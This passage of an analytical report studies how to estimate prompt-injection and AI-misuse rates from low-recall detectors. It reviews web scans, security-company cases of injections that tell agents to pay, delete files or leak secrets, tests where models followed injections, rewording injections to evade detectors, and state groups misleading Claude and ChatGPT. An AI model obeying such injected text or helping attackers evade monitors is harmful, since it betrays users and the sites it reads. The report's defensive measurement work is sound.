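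An estimate of attempted attacks also differs from an estimate of successful ones. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested indirect injections on two small language models with no defence other than a detector, and about two in five succeeded. The detectors caught successful and unsuccessful injections at about the same rate. If both findings held on a live service, 1,000 estimated attempts would mean about 400 successes, and the same recall could be used to estimate attempts and successes. Fewer attacks would succeed against more resistant models.

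Recall has to be measured in the same unit as the detections. Zhang and colleagues warn that their own illustration breaks this rule by applying recall on recurring problems to a share of conversations. Suppose a detector with 5% recall on attempts flags 50 hostile accounts that each made 100 independent attempts. As in the earlier example, the detector has a 99.4% chance of flagging each such account, so the true number is probably about 50. Dividing 50 by 5% would wrongly give an estimate of 1,000.

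## What web scans have found about prompt injection

Researchers who scan the web for prompt injections have the same problem as the operator in the worked example, on a far larger scale. Injections are very rare, the only detector practical to run on every page is a phrase list, and nobody knows its recall. The scans have still found thousands of pages with text intended to redirect AI systems. Much of it seems to come from people who want to annoy or repel bots, and very little is meant to steal data.

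### A search of 1.2 billion pages

The most detailed public scan comes from Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They processed about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which gave them 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They searched for fixed phrases because they judged trained classifiers too resource-intensive for that many pages.

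The researchers took their first phrases from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations of attacks, then swapped in common alternatives for the key words. The final list had 3,963 phrases. The Aho–Corasick algorithm made the search practical because it can find all of them in a single pass through a page. Collecting and processing the data still took about four weeks on 50 parallel workers.

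| Common Crawl results | Matches | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 27,860 | 20,350 | 999 |
| Confirmed as injections | 12,075 | 9,676 | 285 |
| Share confirmed | 43% | 48% | 29% |

About 8 pages per million and 11 hosts per million contained confirmed prompt injections. Without checks for false positives, the host rate would have been 40 per million. False positives especially inflate the host count because a security blog that quotes one injection counts as much as a website with a thousand real ones.

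Reviewers rejected 10,674 of the flagged pages as false positives, or about one in every 112,000 pages scanned. That rate is far lower than any of the trained classifiers described earlier achieved in tests. Still, more than half of the flagged pages were harmless, because pages with detectable injections were even rarer than false positives.

The rates describe pages in an archive, which may differ from the pages that AI agents read. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular websites than on those ranked between 100,000 and one million. An agent that mostly visits popular sites would probably encounter fewer injections per page than the archive contains. Job listings were an exception, with raised rates even on some very popular sites.

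Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 cases from Censys and Shodan, two search engines that find servers by scanning internet addresses instead of following links. This brought the total to 15,387 cases on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The added cases help describe injections but not estimate how common they are, because the researchers searched Censys and Shodan only for pages that matched their phrases. At most 98 hosts appeared in more than one of the three sources, so each source probably lacks many hosts that could be found through the others.

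### Checking the matches

For each match, the researchers extracted the surrounding text and recorded where on the page the match appeared. They grouped matches with the same phrase, context and position, and read a random sample of 1,000 groups to learn what harmless matches looked like. Tutorials and code samples were common examples. They gave similar groups the same label, inspected representative pages in a browser, and reviewed the rest one by one. They counted text as an injection only if it worked as an instruction to a model, rather than just quoting or describing such an instruction.

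Two reviewers divided the matches. They cross-checked 200 from each share and settled disagreements by discussion, but don't report how often they disagreed. Labelling matches in groups made the work feasible, though one wrong label could affect hundreds of matches.

Khodayari and colleagues treated matches in HTTP headers differently, accepting all of them without individual review. A header is a line of information that a web server sends before the page itself, and browsers don't display it. The researchers reasoned that no standard header would contain one of their phrases, so anyone who put one there must have meant it for a machine.

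That rule supplied 5,408 of the 12,075 confirmed cases in Common Crawl, or 45%. Reviewers confirmed only about 30% of the other matches. The researchers' reasoning is good evidence that someone wrote the header text deliberately, but weaker evidence that the text is an attack.

A later scan, *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), found far fewer injections in headers. It examined 217 million responses from Common Crawl and found 7,959 sites sending headers aimed at AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier scan, which counted headers only if they contained a listed phrase. Even so, Khodayari and colleagues found about 4.5 header injections per million responses, compared with 0.14 for Andrews.

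Some of that gap may come from how the scans count cases. A website that sends the same header with a thousand pages could count as one case or a thousand. The scans may also differ on whether jokes aimed at scrapers (programs that copy web content in bulk) count as injection attempts. Excluding the headers gives a more cautious lower bound of 6,667 Common Crawl cases.

Signals Corps, the company that published Andrews's scan, also read the llms.txt files of 113,457 sites, which describe the sites to language models. Two files contained injection attempts, or about 18 per million sites. That is close to the 11 hosts per million in the larger scan, but a rate based on two cases could easily be several times too high or too low.

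### A few websites behind much of the count

Many of the 15,387 cases were near-copies of one another. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them into 363 templates, each with its own basic wording, and 54 of these accounted for 95% of cases. The table lists the six most common templates.

| What the text tells a model to do | Cases | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Return random numbers | 3,504 | 373 |
| Tell a story on a given topic | 1,463 | 2 |
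| Send the user to another website | 1,262 | 1 |
| Stop with an error | 1,181 | 5 |
| Return a fixed text indefinitely | 1,023 | 1,018 |
| Write an editorial on a given topic | 998 | 12 |

A few websites can account for a large share of such a count. Six templates, including three from the table, produced 5,455 cases, more than a third of the total, on at most 11 hosts. If the one website that sends users elsewhere deleted its text, the total would fall by 8%.

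Counting hosts doesn't fully solve the problem. The template with an instruction to output a fixed text indefinitely appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of those in the data, and 1,017 hosts sent an injection in a header named X-LLM. These are probably the same hosts, and a single operator or piece of server software may be responsible for all of them.

The best unit for counting cases depends on who wrote the text. In Common Crawl, website operators were responsible for 9,731 cases on 179 hosts. Another 2,124 cases were in material that other people had placed on a platform, such as job adverts, and these were spread over 2,058 pages. Comments and similar posts accounted for 220 cases on 127 pages. Khodayari and colleagues recommend counting hosts for operators, since one decision can affect every page of a site. They consider pages a useful measure for job adverts, which may have many different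 authors.

About 2,360 people or organisations would be behind the Common Crawl cases if each of those 179 hosts had its own operator and each page of third-party material had its own author. The true number could be much smaller, because one employer can put the same hidden text in hundreds of adverts.

### What the injections try to do

The researchers grouped injections with similar meanings and labelled each group by its apparent aim. Some cases have more than one label, so the table's rows add up to more than the total.

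| Apparent aim | Cases | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or degrade its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material from AI | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the model's instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improve the reputation of a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

About 95% of the disruptive cases are requests for useless output, such as random numbers or endless repetition. Another 157 are attempts to get a model to run commands, some of which would delete files or databases. Nine of the 13 data-theft cases are attempts to get a model to reveal its developer's instructions, and the other four are requests for secrets such as passwords or access keys.

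Many of the injections are defensive. Between 27% and 47% try to protect data or identify bots, depending on how much the labels overlap. For example, some employers hide an instruction in a job advert that tells any AI writing an application to include a telltale phrase. The ICML organisers used the same idea to catch reviewers. The data also include 598 honeypot prompts on 18 hosts, so the scan counted other people's tripwires as injections.

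Khodayari and colleagues classify disruptive injections as offensive, which is doubtful for most of the hosts. Disruptive injections appeared on 1,864 of the 2,042 hosts and data-protection injections on 1,795, so at least 1,617 hosts had both. A website owner who tells scrapers to return random numbers may just want to keep them off the site.

A defensive injection may still matter to an AI company, because it could spoil the answer to a user's question. But the 12,075 confirmed cases include defensive injections, so that total is not a lower bound on criminal attacks against AI agents. Counting only the criminal attacks among them would give a much smaller number.

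### Persistence and success against models

The researchers checked older Internet Archive copies of the affected Common Crawl pages to find out how long injections last. Among pages with a copy from the relevant date, 93% already contained an injection three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier.

These figures overstate how long injections last, because the researchers started with pages that still had an injection in October 2025 and so missed any that had been added and removed before then. They also tracked injections forward in time, in the visible parts of pages or in page elements that can be hidden from view, and about 34% of these had disappeared by January 2026. Some websites may have shown the researchers' browser a different page, but the researchers tried to rule this out by reloading pages and checking them by hand.

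Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%). The highest rate was 8%, for small models reading plain text. Two closed models, one of them OpenAI's GPT-5.4, followed injections in 0.6% of trials. All 13 models are older than today's leading models.

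The format mattered more than the size of the model:

| What the model received | Trials in which it followed the injection | Trials that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text of the page | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page's visible structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The researchers think code and page structure help a model recognise hidden text, while plain text makes an injection look like ordinary content. Some models also failed to answer because the full response was too long, which doesn't show that they resisted the injection.

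The 3.9% figure may understate the risk from plain text. About half of the injections in the data were in headers, which software normally discards when it extracts a page's text. If the 100 test cases had a similar mix, many of the plain-text trials contained no injection for the model to follow. The test is also weak evidence about agents that can spend money or send emails, because the models only had to write a summary.

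### What the search phrases built into the results

Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections tell the model to abandon its current task, and they advise defenders to look for such wording first. But they found the injections by searching for a list of phrases, so they could only find text that contained one of them. The phrases they give as examples are mostly commands to disregard earlier instructions. The list also includes changes of role and attempts to extract hidden information, but they don't say how many phrases of each kind it contains.

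If most of the phrases are overrides, the search would find mostly overrides whatever else was on the web. The 99% figure would then reflect the choice of phrases, and a defender who followed the advice would mainly get better at catching attacks that phrase lists already catch. The search method also partly explains the heavy reuse of templates, because it is less likely to find attacks with unusual wording.

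The results on aims are less circular, because the phrases may show that a text is written for a model but usually don't determine which request follows. The same opening can precede a request for random numbers or for a product recommendation. Still, the shares apply only to injections with stock wording. Data thieves have more reason than pranksters to avoid such wording, so the 13 data-theft cases could understate theft's share.

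The choice of sources affected where injections were found. Headers contained 45% of the cases from Common Crawl but about 75% of those added from Censys and Shodan. In the combined data, 80% of hosts had an injection in a header, largely because Censys supplied most of the hosts.

Khodayari and colleagues call their result a "lower bound measurement of explicit text-based prompt injections" and do not say how many injections they missed. The phrases they searched for could miss indirect wording, disguised text, languages other than English and new kinds of attack. The search did not cover images or most pages that require a login. A website could also show an injection only to AI agents and give Common Crawl a harmless page.

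The figure of 8 pages per million can't be turned into an estimate of the total without the phrase list's recall. If the list caught half of all injections, the true rate would be about 16 pages per million. If it caught only 3.5%, as a different phrase list did in Shire and Kim's test, the true rate would be about 230 pages per million.

### Google's scan

Thomas Brunner, Yu-Han Liu and Moni Pande of Google also searched Common Crawl and published their findings in April 2026. They first looked for popular injection phrases, then used the Gemini model to classify each match by its purpose and by whether it fitted the rest of the page. People then reviewed the results.

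The phrase search alone gave an "overwhelming number" of false positives. Most matches were in research papers, educational posts and articles about prompt injection. Gemini made it possible to sort the matches without reading every one. But like any two-stage detector, the process can't recover an injection that the phrase search missed, and Gemini may have wrongly discarded some that the search found.

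The genuine injections included pranks that try to change an assistant's tone and attempts to promote a business. Some were helpful, such as a request to add relevant context to a summary. Others tried to keep AI systems away, and one of these sent them to a page that never finished loading. The researchers also found a few attempts to steal data and several commands to delete a user's files. Most of the harmful ones looked like experiments or pranks by individual website owners. Almost none used the more advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025, though searching for popular phrases is a poor way to find advanced attacks.

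Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. It published no counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Chance could easily explain the smaller change. Even the larger one might come from a few websites adding the same text to hundreds of pages, which Khodayari and colleagues' results show is possible. The snapshots also range from 2 to 3 billion pages, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for size.

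Common Crawl leaves out most social media. The Google researchers said they would study social media separately, since people had already seen prompt injections there.

### Cases from security companies

Security companies also find injections while protecting their customers or investigating suspicious websites. These cases can reveal more about an attacker than a large scan does, but companies tend to publish the most striking ones.

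*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes 12 cases of prompt injection in detail. It also covers a scam advertisement from December 2025 that contained 24 injection attempts, all meant to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the ad. The team had not seen an attack of this kind before and knew of no confirmed case in which one had worked on a real advertising system.

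Visible text was the most common way of delivering an injection in Unit 42's wider data, at 37.8%. In the large scan, however, Khodayari and colleagues could confirm that only 236 of 15,387 cases (1.5%) were visible. The difference may come from where each team looked, since text in a header is never visible.

Unit 42 also sorted injections by aim and classed 14.2% as attempts to destroy data, while command injections of every kind made up only 1% of the larger collection. Unit 42 gives no totals, but the shares for its three most common aims (28.6%, 14.2% and 9.5%) are very close to 6, 3 and 2 cases out of 21. Many larger totals would also fit.

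A month later, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described ten live cases that the security company Forcepoint had found with just four trigger phrases. They included requests for payments, an attempt to obtain a secret key and a command to delete files. Sewani warns that the same phrases flag articles by people trying to stop such attacks. Unit 42's article is an example, since it opens with a note telling AI agents not to follow the commands it describes.

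Sewani considers his cases more threatening than Google's researchers considered theirs, but some have an innocent explanation. The text that asks for a secret key also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking puzzle, so it may be part of one. Another injection is labelled "AI funnies". Sewani thinks the label was meant to pass as a developer's note, but it may be accurate. He also takes shared wording on several websites as a sign of organised attackers. People could instead have copied a joke from each other, and Khodayari and colleagues found much more extensive reuse with no evidence of coordination.

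*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, presents a stronger case for criminal intent. It describes a fake software documentation site that tells AI agents to buy a $3 licence, and another site that impersonates a cryptocurrency service. Both sites were designed to rank highly in search results so that agents would find them. The first site's hidden text presents the payment as a routine step, so a search for override phrases might miss it.

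Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, then tested it with 26 models and no real money. The agent paid when it ran on four of the models (15%), compared with 1.6% of the summarising trials, but Zscaler tested only one site, which was written to exploit that kind of agent. In the test of the fake cryptocurrency site, two models judged the site legitimate in some conditions, but none did when they could also see the real one. The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, so those payments aren't evidence that the attack had worked on anyone.

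| Source | Where it looked | Published cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Half of a Common Crawl snapshot | 12,075 | 8 pages per million |
| Andrews | Headers in Common Crawl | 30 | 0.14 per million responses |
| Google | Several Common Crawl snapshots | A few examples, no total | Unknown |
| Unit 42 | Its own security data | 12, plus the scam advertisement | Unknown |
| Sewani | Forcepoint's security data | 10 | Unknown |
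| Zscaler | Two campaigns and related websites | 11 websites | Unknown |

Adding these cases together would count some of them twice. Unit 42 and Sewani both describe a website that tells agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. A request to print the word "cabbage" five million times appears in both Unit 42's article and the examples from the large scan.

In March, Unit 42 listed a website that tries to make agents buy running shoes, and treated it as a separate case. Zscaler later found that the site was part of a campaign of ten sites that all linked to the same account on GitHub, a service for publishing software. The account had a software project for each site, including the fake documentation site. Anyone who followed the link from the running-shoe site could have found the other nine without a detector that recognised their text.

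## Whether the attackers caught are less skilled than those missed

The attacks that detectors catch often look crude. For instance, most of the harmful injections in Google's web scan looked like experiments or pranks. This may be because most attackers are crude, or because skilled attackers evade detectors more often. In the second case, treating the logged attacks as typical of all attacks would be selection bias, and operators would be missing the most capable attackers.

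### A model with two groups of attacks

Suppose a service receives 1,000 attacks, half of them crude and half skilled. Its detector catches 60% of the crude attacks but only 2% of the skilled ones.

| | Crude | Skilled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Detected | 300 | 10 | 310 |
| Missed | 200 | 490 | 690 |

Half of all attacks are skilled, but about 97% of the detected attacks are crude. Of the attacks the detector misses, 71% are skilled.

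The size of the distortion depends on the ratio of the two recalls. The detector is 30 times as likely to catch a crude attack as a skilled one, so odds of 1 to 1 among all attacks become 30 to 1 among detected attacks. An operator who knew this ratio could divide the odds among detected attacks by it to estimate the odds among all attacks. The next table shows this calculation for the same 300 crude and 10 skilled detections.

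| Recall on crude attacks divided by recall on skilled attacks | Skilled share of all attacks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 100 | 77% |

If the ratio is 1, the logs are accurate and nearly all attacks are crude. If it is 100, most attacks are skilled. Both explanations can be partly right, as in the row where the ratio is 10. More alarms wouldn't show which ratio is correct, because ten times as many attacks would produce 3,000 crude and 100 skilled detections, which is still 97% crude.

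The bias toward catching less skilled attackers can be much smaller over a whole campaign than on a single attempt. Suppose a detector flags 60% of crude attempts and 2% of skilled ones, and that 500 crude attackers make two attempts each while 500 skilled attackers make 100 each. If attempts are independent, the detector flags 84% of the crude attackers at least once and 87% of the skilled ones, so about half of the attackers it catches are skilled. But skilled attackers may rehearse elsewhere, and if they then need only one attempt each, they make up about 2% of the attackers caught.

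### Wording and effectiveness

The model assumes that skilled attacks are harder to detect. That is true by definition if "skilled" means good at avoiding detectors, but less obvious if it means effective.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Md Anas Biswas tested Protect AI's classifier and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 on five datasets, four of which contained attacks. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset, then kept that threshold for the others.

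| Kind of attack | Missed by Protect AI | Missed by Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Missed by Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Direct injections | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Indirect injections that add harmful content | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Indirect injections that change how a model does its task | 69% | 69% | 97% |

The fifth set contained only harmless prompts with suspicious words in them, and the detectors flagged between 13% and 46% of those.

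All three detectors were poor at detecting the attacks in the last row, which change a model's behaviour without adding harmful content. They did best on jailbreaks, many of which use role play. Inventing a role-play scenario probably takes more effort than planting a plain instruction in a document, so the detectors were not just catching the least skilful attacks.

Biswas found that the indirect injections worked about equally often whether or not a detector caught them. For Protect AI's classifier and the larger Prompt Guard, missed injections worked 38% to 44% of the time and caught ones worked 37% to 46% of the time. With only 210 attacks, the test could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The smaller Prompt Guard caught only 11 attacks, too few for a useful comparison.

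The likely reason is that these detectors respond to an attack's wording, which may have little to do with whether the attack works. In a separate test, Biswas gave the detectors instructions with harmful and harmless wording, both alone and inside documents. Prompt Guard's scores depended mainly on how harmful the wording was, and hardly at all on whether the instruction was in a document. Logs from such a detector would misrepresent how attackers word their attacks, but might still accurately reflect how often the attacks work.

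Avoiding a detector can make an attack weaker. Biswas had a language model reword 91 injections to get past each of two detectors, then tried the reworded injections on the smaller of the two models in that test.

| Detector | Originals flagged | Reworded versions flagged | Originals that worked | Reworded versions that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 37 | 1 | 35 | 14 |
| Protect AI | 32 | 12 | 35 | 18 |

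Against Prompt Guard, the original attacks caused about one alarm per success, and the reworded ones caused one per 14 successes. But the reworded attacks would take 2.5 times as many attempts per success. A spy might accept the extra attempts, while someone who doesn't mind getting caught would do better with the originals. The attackers missing from the logs may therefore be those with the most reason to hide, not necessarily the most skilled. A better rewording method would probably also weaken the attacks less.

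These results come from benchmark attacks, which don't show how skilled real attackers are, and all the indirect injections came from one collection. The target models were also small (3 billion and 7 billion parameters). Results could differ for a leading model whose developer has trained it to resist known attacks. Detectors also learn from known attacks, so an unfamiliar attack might get past both the detector and the model's own resistance. Missed attacks would then succeed more often than caught ones, as the selection argument predicts.

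### Why most attackers may really be crude

Crude attacks take little time, even counting the failures. Suppose a crude attempt takes a minute and works 5% of the time, while a careful one takes two hours and works half the time. Each success then takes the crude attacker 20 minutes on average and the careful attacker four hours. The careful approach makes sense only if getting caught has serious consequences, and losing a free account that takes a few minutes to replace isn't serious. A tripwire that only records attacks gives attackers even less reason to hide, since nothing happens to them when it goes off.

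Evidence from influence campaigns fits this explanation. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* describes AI-enabled campaigns of varying quality, some of which rely mainly on mass-produced, low-quality posts that get little response. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, judged the response from publicly visible engagement figures, so this evidence doesn't depend on an AI company's detectors. It may still have a similar bias, because repetitive posts are easier to recognise as one campaign.

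Capable groups also use widely available tools. The state-backed group that used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group's own software mainly connected those tools to the model. An investigator who saw only the tools might have thought the group was unskilled.

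Attackers' skill is also becoming easier to overestimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concludes that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, because AI can supply expertise that attackers lack. One group in the report, which included two undergraduates, targeted roughly 50 organisations and found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

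In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Each account was scored from 0 to 100 on the threat posed by its user, how much Claude had contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The user's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score. The number of attack techniques was a similarly weak guide to danger, with a correlation of 0.27. The 2025 espionage group got the maximum score with 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more.

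Selection could have biased the correlation between skill and risk in either direction. If Anthropic notices skilled users only when they do something flagrant, the skilled accounts in the sample will be unusually dangerous and the correlation will be too high. If the most dangerous skilled users escape detection, it will be too low. Guru and colleagues also included only accounts with enough recorded detail to classify.

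About 84% of the 832 accounts had used Claude for techniques that help attackers avoid detection. The most and least dangerous users did so at roughly the same rate, so an interest in evasion is a poor sign of a dangerous attacker. These users were still caught, perhaps because they were trying to hide from their victims' security software and not from Anthropic.

The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers' behaviour changed, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. In the two-group model, better detection could explain the whole increase if recall on the riskier accounts had grown by a factor of 2.5 relative to recall on the others.

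### Capable groups that AI companies have caught

In the 2025 espionage campaign, a detector caught a capable group even though each of its tasks looked legitimate when judged alone. The operators had misled Claude about the purpose of the work, but according to Anthropic, "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than a person could type them.

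After noticing the group, Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it identified them. By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets. Anthropic does not say when the group first used Claude, so it is unclear how long the campaign ran undetected.

The group was skilled, but the volume of its requests exposed it. A low-recall detector can therefore sometimes reveal a very capable attacker, if the monitoring covers patterns across requests as well as the wording of each one. An equally skilled group that sent a few dozen requests a day might have gone unnoticed, so the case isn't evidence that Anthropic catches most state-backed groups.

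OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators secretly controlled a think tank in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished under the journalists' names.

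OpenAI rates the impact of influence campaigns from 1 to 6. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) notes that few had scored above 1 or 2 before a Russian campaign scored 5 and an Iranian one scored 4. Earlier scores may have been low because most campaigns have little impact, or because OpenAI missed the more successful ones. The two high scores show that its methods can also catch campaigns that succeed.

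The Russian operators revealed much about their operation in their own internal reports. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and much less to create fake material. Some of the reports discussed wages and decisions about hiring and firing staff. Johnson says OpenAI inferred from these that the operators probably ran the think tank, rather than working for it or observing it.

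Darren Linvill, who studies online influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI as a shortcut "helped get them caught". But he was commenting from outside OpenAI, and neither NPR nor Johnson explains what first drew OpenAI's attention to the accounts. The reports may have triggered the investigation, or investigators may have found the reports after something else triggered it.

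Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Russian and Iranian groups both hid their locations with VPNs and wrote their prompts mainly in Russian or Persian. Those habits could help an investigator connect accounts, but many harmless users share them. The Iranian campaign's fake journalists had articles published between July 2025 and October 2026, so the campaign had been placing material for more than a year before OpenAI announced the disruption.

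In both campaigns, people who were good at placing stories in the media were less good at hiding from an AI company, which can see preparations and internal documents that never reach the public. Someone who checks every published article for signs of a false identity may still use the same chatbot account to write up the week's work.

The hackers in Anthropic's 2026 report show a similar split. One espionage group, which Anthropic links to the Russian state, used Claude to monitor whether security products recognised its malware and to rebuild any malware they detected. This protected the malware on victims' computers, but Anthropic could observe the work because the group was using Claude. The report also describes some criminals' operational security as "mixed". One of them ran an elaborate system that searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys, but exposed the address of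 one of the servers involved.

Stolen access can help attackers of any skill level avoid identification. In one case, a single activist ran a month-long campaign using stolen API keys, the codes that give software access to a model. Requests made with a stolen key appear under its owner's name, mixed with the owner's ordinary requests, so an AI company may detect the attacks but attribute them to the wrong person.

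Companies also select which detected cases to publish, and this selection favors skilled attackers, the opposite of the bias in detection. Anthropic chose the "most notable and novel" activity for its 2026 report and says these cases aren't typical. In the two-group model, if a company published all ten skilled detections and two of the crude ones, skilled attacks would make up 83% of its published cases, compared with 3% of all its detections and 50% of the attacks on its service. So neither published cases nor raw alarms are representative of all attackers.

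### Evidence from outside the detector

Choosing between the two explanations takes evidence that someone collected without relying on the same detector.

| Evidence | If detectors miss most skilled attacks | If most attackers really are crude |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations that start from damage | Many attacks use methods rarely seen in the alarms | Most attacks resemble those in the alarms |
| Reports from victims | Many skilled attacks caused no alarm | Skilled attacks are rare, with or without an alarm |
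| Criminal forums | Buyers pay for ways to avoid detectors | Buyers mostly want cheap, ready-made tools |
| A detector that works differently | Its additional catches are mostly skilled | Its additional catches are mostly crude |

Investigating a small number of attacks could show whether the share that are skilled is closer to 50% or 3%. Suppose investigators work out how 20 randomly chosen attacks were carried out. If half of all attacks are skilled, about ten of the 20 should be. If only 3% are, the investigators would probably find at most one skilled attack, and would find three or more only about 2% of the time.

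Real investigations usually begin when someone notices damage, not with a random sample, so they overrepresent attacks that succeed. That would make skilled attacks look too common if they succeed more often, or too rare if skilled attackers leave fewer traces. Victims' reports have the same weakness, because people notice missing money but may not notice that their AI assistant has copied their files to a stranger.

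In the Russian influence case, OpenAI used public evidence to check the operators' claims, made in their reports, that they had caused various events. It found that they had taken credit for some events they had nothing to do with, so an estimate of the campaign's success based only on the intercepted reports would have been too high. But fact-checks and official denials suggested that some of the campaign's false stories had spread widely, so an estimate based only on the modest volume of AI-generated material might have been too low.

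Two organisations sometimes find the same capable group independently. In July 2026, Microsoft described a method of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic later reported that a Russian espionage group it had investigated had used the same method. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an influence campaign that Anthropic had exposed to an actor whose earlier campaign OpenAI had stopped.

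By the logic of capture-recapture, if such overlaps were common among skilled groups, relatively few of those groups would remain undiscovered. Two examples can't show how common the overlaps are. The lists also aren't fully independent. AI companies share information about attackers, and OpenAI made its connection with the help of Anthropic's published report. A group that one company bans may also move to another company's model.

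A second detector on the same service can also provide evidence, but only if it misses different attacks. Biswas tried a general-purpose language model as a judge, with its threshold set to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in the same set as before. It missed 80% of the injections that change how a model does its task, the same kind of attack the other detectors missed, despite working differently. The judge tended to score those attacks higher than harmless documents, so a lower threshold could have caught more of them. An operator who compared the two kinds of detector at their original settings might wrongly conclude that few such attacks existed.

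Reading the requests that scored just below the alarm threshold wouldn't have helped much either, because Biswas found that the detectors gave most missed attacks scores close to zero, well below even the very low thresholds in the test. A rule based on behaviour is more likely to add new information. Suppose such a rule catches 10% of each group in the two-group model, whatever their wording. Half of its 100 detections would be crude attacks, compared with 97% for the text detector. A rule based on failed tool calls might catch a smaller share of skilled attackers, since they may make fewer mistakes.

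Criminal forums show attackers before they attack anyone. On these forums, the security company Bitsight found an autonomous hacking tool for sale that runs on stolen API keys, and a 67% rise in discussion of AI agents (Pogorelec, 2026, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*). Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, describes a surge in AI tools for cybercrime, citing Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are also developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents.

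Forum posts show that some criminals are interested in attacking or misusing AI systems, but they are weak evidence of how often criminals do so. Sellers exaggerate, and people discuss tools they never use. Forums also leave out state-backed groups that build their own tools and anyone who works alone.

A market in attack tools also complicates the two-group model, because an attack's sophistication may reflect the skill of the tool's developer rather than the sender's. A buyer with no expertise can send attacks that belong in the skilled group if the tool is good at avoiding detectors. When a crude tool is popular, many buyers will send similar attacks, and a single new detection rule could catch them all.

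## When a change in alarms means a change in attacks

A single new rule that catches a popular attack tool can double an operator's alarms overnight, even if nobody is attacking more often. Trends are therefore harder to learn from a low-recall detector than they look. If a detector always caught the same 20% of attacks, a 10% rise in confirmed detections would mean roughly a 10% rise in attacks, and the operator wouldn't need to know the recall. But recall can change from month to month, and so can several other things that affect the count.

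### Five causes of a change

For a service that receives N requests, the expected number of alarms is:

N × (p r + (1 − p) f)

As before, p is the prevalence of attacks, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. The number of alarms depends on these three quantities and the number of requests. It also depends on what the detector scans and what counts as one alarm. The first row of this table is the worked example, with a million requests. Each of the other rows changes one thing, which doubles the alarms to about 600.

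| What changes | Attacks | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Traffic doubles | 2,000 | 400 | 200 | 300 |
| Prevalence rises from 0.1% to 0.25% | 2,500 | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| Recall rises from 20% to 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| False positive rate rises from 0.01% to 0.04% | 1,000 | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| The log starts to record each alarm twice | 1,000 | 400 | 200 | 600 |

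An operator can identify some of these causes fairly easily. Dividing the number of alarms by the number of requests shows whether traffic has grown, and reading the alarms shows whether false ones have increased. A record of changes to the system should show whether the counting rule changed. Higher prevalence and higher recall are much harder to tell apart, because they can produce the same counts of true alarms, false alarms and requests.

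Changes in the number of attacks and in recall can also hide each other. Suppose monthly attacks double from 1,000 to 2,000 while recall falls from 20% to 8%. The detector then catches 160 attacks instead of 200. An operator who still assumed 20% recall would estimate 800 attacks and might announce an improvement, even though missed attacks rose from 800 to 1,840.

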